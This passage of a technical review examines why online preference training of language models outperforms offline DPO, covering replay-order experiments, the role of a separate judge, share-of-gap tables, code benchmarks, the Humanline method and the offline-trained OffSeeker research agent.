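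### Replaying the answers out of order

To separate the effect of freshness from that of the preference model, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run. A new copy of the starting model that trains on these pairs in their original order makes the same updates and ends with the same weights. They then shuffled the pairs. The answers and labels stayed the same, but the copy no longer trained on each pair when its behaviour matched that of the model that generated it.

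Training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than training on the stored ones. The preference model had labelled the shuffled pairs too, so its labels can't explain why the online run did so much better, and neither can total coverage. The difference seems to depend on whether the data cover the model's likely answers at the time it trains on them. After shuffling, the model may train on an answer from the final policy before it would write anything similar, or learn to reject an early mistake that it stopped making long ago.

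The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to matching online training. Having the right answers somewhere in the data may have been enough there, but a team can only get those answers by first running online training.

A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, which fell only as the order became more random. This fits the later finding that semi-online DPO works about as well as fully online DPO. In the replay, the learning curves also drifted far apart when one or two batches were missing or the same text was split into different tokens, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

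### Better answers and pairs closer to the SFT model

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because stored answers are worse than the ones an online run produces. They had the final online policy write both answers to every prompt and the large judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, even after 20,000 steps.

In theory, the best policy for preference pairs sampled from a strong model should outperform that model, but only if the pairs could include any possible answer. In practice, a strong model's samples cover a narrow range of answers that the SFT model rarely produces. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on pairs from much larger models made the Tulu 3 SFT model worse, perhaps for the same reason.

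The team then made pairs from models at different stages of online training. Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairing an SFT answer with one from a policy 800 steps into online training did about as well as using the stored pairs, and which did better depended on the dataset. Pairing an 800-step answer with a 4,000-step answer did much worse, even though the two should have differed clearly in quality. A large difference between the answers evidently doesn't help much if both are far from what the model writes.

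This is good evidence for starting with familiar answers, including in one-sided pairs.

### What the separate judge contributes

The online runs also had a more accurate pair classifier. The preference model agreed with the large judge on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at around 70%. The preference model had an easier task because it received both answers together.

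Tang and colleagues found little connection between how accurately an offline policy ranked the stored pairs and how good its own answers were. Online policies produced the best answers but ranked the stored pairs slightly worse than chance. Every run made the stored chosen answers less likely, especially the offline runs. The offline policies learned to rank the pairs largely by making the rejected answers even less likely.

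So a policy doesn't need to be good at ranking old pairs. But a separate preference model that ranks new answers accurately could still account for a large part of the online advantage. Zhang and colleagues call this model a key factor, though they accept that learning from the policy's own answers is probably part of the explanation. Their comparison of offline and iterative DPO changes both the answers and the judge, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

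In Lin and colleagues' experiment, new answers raised the win rate by 1.0 point when the implicit reward judged them and by 3.8 points when a separate reward model did, so roughly three quarters of the 3.8-point gain depended on the separate model. The experiment tested only one small model on one benchmark, but it shows that new answers may do little without a good judge.

A good reward model doesn't make answers sampled before training as useful as answers sampled during it. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model for every run on open-ended tasks, and offline DPO still fell far behind online training.

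A fixed judge also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model's accuracy fell as new answers moved away from its training data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) similarly warns that training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weaker model's labels may work poorly in online DPO unless the reward model keeps up with the policy.

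### A different loss and larger models

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair, which doesn't explicitly lower the probability of the rejected answer. Online training still beat offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the two were about equal. So the gap isn't limited to losses that contrast two answers.

With this loss, however, training on the shuffled pairs matched online training fairly closely, possibly because the shuffled data contain good answers from later policies that the model can imitate. This would also explain an apparent conflict with Noukhovitch and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning on the better of two samples works poorly on old data. Their old samples came only from earlier versions of the model.

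Finally, the team tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the preference model at 770 million. Online training stayed ahead, but on two of three tasks its lead over training on shuffled pairs shrank considerably, which suggests that order matters less for larger models. Its lead over training on the stored pairs shrank more slowly, and the results for Chatbot Arena were unclear. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so extending the trend to today's models would be risky.

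### The share of the gap that new pairs close

Tang and colleagues' curves show that the gap is real but don't put a number on the part due to old pairs. Experiments that include offline DPO, refreshed DPO and a reinforcement-learning method allow a simple calculation:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{refreshed DPO}-\text{offline DPO}}{\text{reinforcement learning}-\text{offline DPO}}.$$

A share of 100% means that DPO with new pairs matched reinforcement learning, and a higher share means that DPO did better. The table uses the fully online DPO results from Lanchantin and colleagues.

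| Test | Offline DPO | Refreshed DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue reward | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 (PPO) | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 (PPO) | 14% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 (GRPO) | 114% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 (GRPO) | 136% |
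| Lanchantin and colleagues, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 (GRPO) | 76% |

These percentages are less exact than they look, because each divides one noisy difference by another. The dialogue result is a good example. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's human-preference dialogues and scored its answers with a reward model they had not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 prompts. The next table gives wins minus losses.

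| Opponent | DPO on stored pairs | Repeated DPO | PPO | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | +37 | +41 | +45 | 50% |
| Dataset's chosen answers | +31 | +28 | +35 | −75% |

Each margin has a sampling error of seven or eight points, so GPT-4's comparisons can't distinguish the three methods. The reward scores are probably more informative, though they come from a model with its own biases. On SafeRLHF, repeated DPO matched PPO on safety but remained far behind on helpfulness.

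### Xu and colleagues' code experiments

CodeContests is a set of programming-competition problems. CodeLlama-34B generated 1,000 programs for each problem, and ten of them, selected using the problem's public examples, were run on the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems. After one epoch of DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none and often produced meaningless fragments. Repeated DPO reached 3.2%, still far below the SFT model, so the 14% share reflects a partial recovery from a collapse.

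The share of the gap can't be calculated for APPS, an easier set of programming problems, because there is no ordinary offline DPO result for it. The table gives the percentage of problems CodeLlama-34B solved within five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO with basic settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
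| PPO after tuning | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO struggles with hard code even when test cases provide nearly perfect labels. But many of the pairs on APPS weren't fully on-policy. The model wrote five programs per problem, and if none passed the tests, a solution from the dataset was paired as the chosen answer with one of the model's failed attempts. In *AIR*, training on pairs that always rejected the model's own answer left it slightly worse than no training, so the way the APPS pairs were built may explain DPO's difficulty there. Repeated DPO on CodeContests had the same problem if it followed the same procedure.

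DPO also trained for only one epoch on code, because it was already making the model worse, while PPO trained for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Much of PPO's success came from tuning. With basic settings, it did worse on APPS than repeated DPO. It pulled ahead after the team normalized the advantages, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. On introductory problems, these changes added 26 points, more than twice the final difference between PPO and repeated DPO. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how well the reinforcement learning is tuned.

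### Why the shares differ

The most important difference is probably how often the model succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47% of Math500 before training, so it would have produced both right and wrong answers to most mathematics problems of similar difficulty. On CodeContests, the SFT version of CodeLlama-34B solved only 0.9% of problems within ten attempts, so it would rarely produce the right answer that a DPO pair needs. PPO, however, can learn from a single success whenever one appears, and sixteen epochs give it more chances.

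The studies also start from different baselines. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs already used the model's own answers, so their shares of the gap measure the effect of freshness alone on open-ended prompts, and of freshness plus reference updates on mathematics. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, repeated DPO changed which model wrote the answers, how old the pairs were and how they were labelled, all at once, but still closed only part of the gap. Those runs may have refreshed their pairs too rarely. PPO's loss or its careful tuning could account for the rest.

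The mathematics runs also offer little reason to blame the DPO loss, since adding GRPO's loss to it brought no clear benefit.

When a model already solves a fair share of its prompts, the gap probably comes mostly from old pairs and little from the choice of loss. For problems the model almost never solves, the code experiments can't distinguish a weakness of DPO from badly built pairs. A better test would run DPO on code with pairs made only from the model's own right and wrong programs, refresh those pairs every few updates, and use as many samples as PPO does.

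### Closing the gap with old answers

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that a model can match online performance without online data. They start from prospect theory, which holds that people judging risky choices tend to overweight extreme outcomes, for example by treating a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%. They propose that a model should learn from answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. In their view, fresh samples work well because they come close to this perceived distribution. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates how people distort probabilities.

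Their method makes two changes to an existing loss:

1. Every $k$ steps, the policy's weights replace the reference model's, after the program computes the loss but before it updates the policy. With $k = 1$, the reference is always one update behind.
2. Before the loss uses them, the program limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5. A token that has become more than about 4.5 times as probable as under the reference, or less than about 0.22 times, stops contributing to the update.

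In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. With $k = 1$, the margin reflects only the latest update, so it should stay near zero and the weight near 0.5. The model then keeps learning from pairs it already ranks correctly, and nothing in the DPO loss keeps it near its starting point.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with three losses, including KTO, which uses single answers labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. The online runs sampled new answers every 32 steps. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, and the share of the gap between offline and online training that Humanline closed.

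| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Share closed, length-controlled | Share closed, raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 98% | 59% |
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 95% | 11% |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 102% | 89% |

The length-controlled results are impressive, but the raw win rates are less so, partly because the Humanline models wrote shorter answers. The stored answers in this test had also been generated earlier by Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, not by a different model. But Humanline worked about as well with answers from Gemma-2-9B, raising the win rate from 18.6% with ordinary DPO to 26.3%.

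The source of the answers mattered more for Gemma-2-27B. The table again gives length-controlled win rates with DPO.

| Stored answers from | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 56.6 | 67.5 | 66.5 |

With Llama's answers, Humanline closed only 43% of the gap, and Liu and colleagues say the method won't work with every dataset. In a separate test, training on the quarter of answers least likely under the starting model gave significantly worse results. Tokens in that quarter had a geometric mean probability of 36% to 70%, so the useful answers were already quite likely under that model. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about pairs close to the SFT model.

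Updating the reference model produced most of the improvement, and without it the result was as bad as ordinary offline training. Updating the reference without clipping still fell short of online training. Some of the gain attributed to new pairs in the earlier shares may therefore come from updating the reference, because Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO and Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs updated the reference along with the answers. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended test, new answers brought a large gain with a fixed reference.

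Adding Humanline raised the win rate by 6.8 points for offline DPO but only 1.9 points for online DPO, so new answers and a moving reference may be partial substitutes. If either change alone can close most of the gap, their separate shares will add up to more than 100%, and neither is the sole explanation.

On mathematics, Liu and colleagues tested less frequent sampling rather than a fixed dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 64 times as many answers once every 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule than with new samples at every step. With Humanline, GRPO on the same schedule matched the online run's accuracy of 59.3% after 1,600 steps. The reference model had to be updated less often here, every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

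The psychological explanation has less support than the method. The distortion's shape comes from experiments with money, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how people perceive a model's answers. Human perception has no obvious role when a program checks answers to math problems. But the practical advantage doesn't depend on the theory. On instruction following, GRPO with Humanline took less than a sixth of the time online GRPO took, when the answers had already been generated.

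### A research agent trained offline

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) makes a similar case for research agents, which answer hard questions through many rounds of web search. Online training is especially expensive for these agents because every attempt calls outside services. In the paper's test, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

*OffSeeker* first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches. The fine-tuned model then attempted new tasks several times each, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task, and about 21,000 pairs in total for DPO. Because the model being trained made all the attempts, *OffSeeker* tests a single on-policy batch rather than off-policy data.

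The final model is strong for its size. It beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. But the two agents also learned from different examples before preference training or reinforcement learning, so it is more informative to compare how much the last stage added to each agent. The table gives these changes in percentage points for the agents whose results the paper lists both before and after that stage. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web.

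| Agent | Last stage | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| DeepDive-9B | Reinforcement learning | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Reinforcement learning | +15.8 | +10.9 |

WebSailor's gains show that online training can add far more than OffSeeker's offline DPO did, but WebSailor is larger and started from a higher score, so we can't infer from them what reinforcement learning would have done for OffSeeker. Much of OffSeeker's strength probably comes from supervised fine-tuning on good examples. The paper supports the claim that a team can build a useful agent without online training, but not that online training would add nothing.

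The claim that offline training has no search costs also needs correcting, because the model had to search the web to produce its pairs. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 attempts. Under the paper's assumptions of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, those searches cost about $315, close to the cost of the 50 GRPO steps. The advantage of offline data is that other teams can reuse it without paying for the searches again.

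Some recent models combine the approaches. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model family whose 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions both went through reinforcement learning before any DPO. The smaller model then received only online DPO. The larger one first trained on stored answers from a pool of 24 models, which broadly improved its abilities, and then received online DPO with the same prompts.
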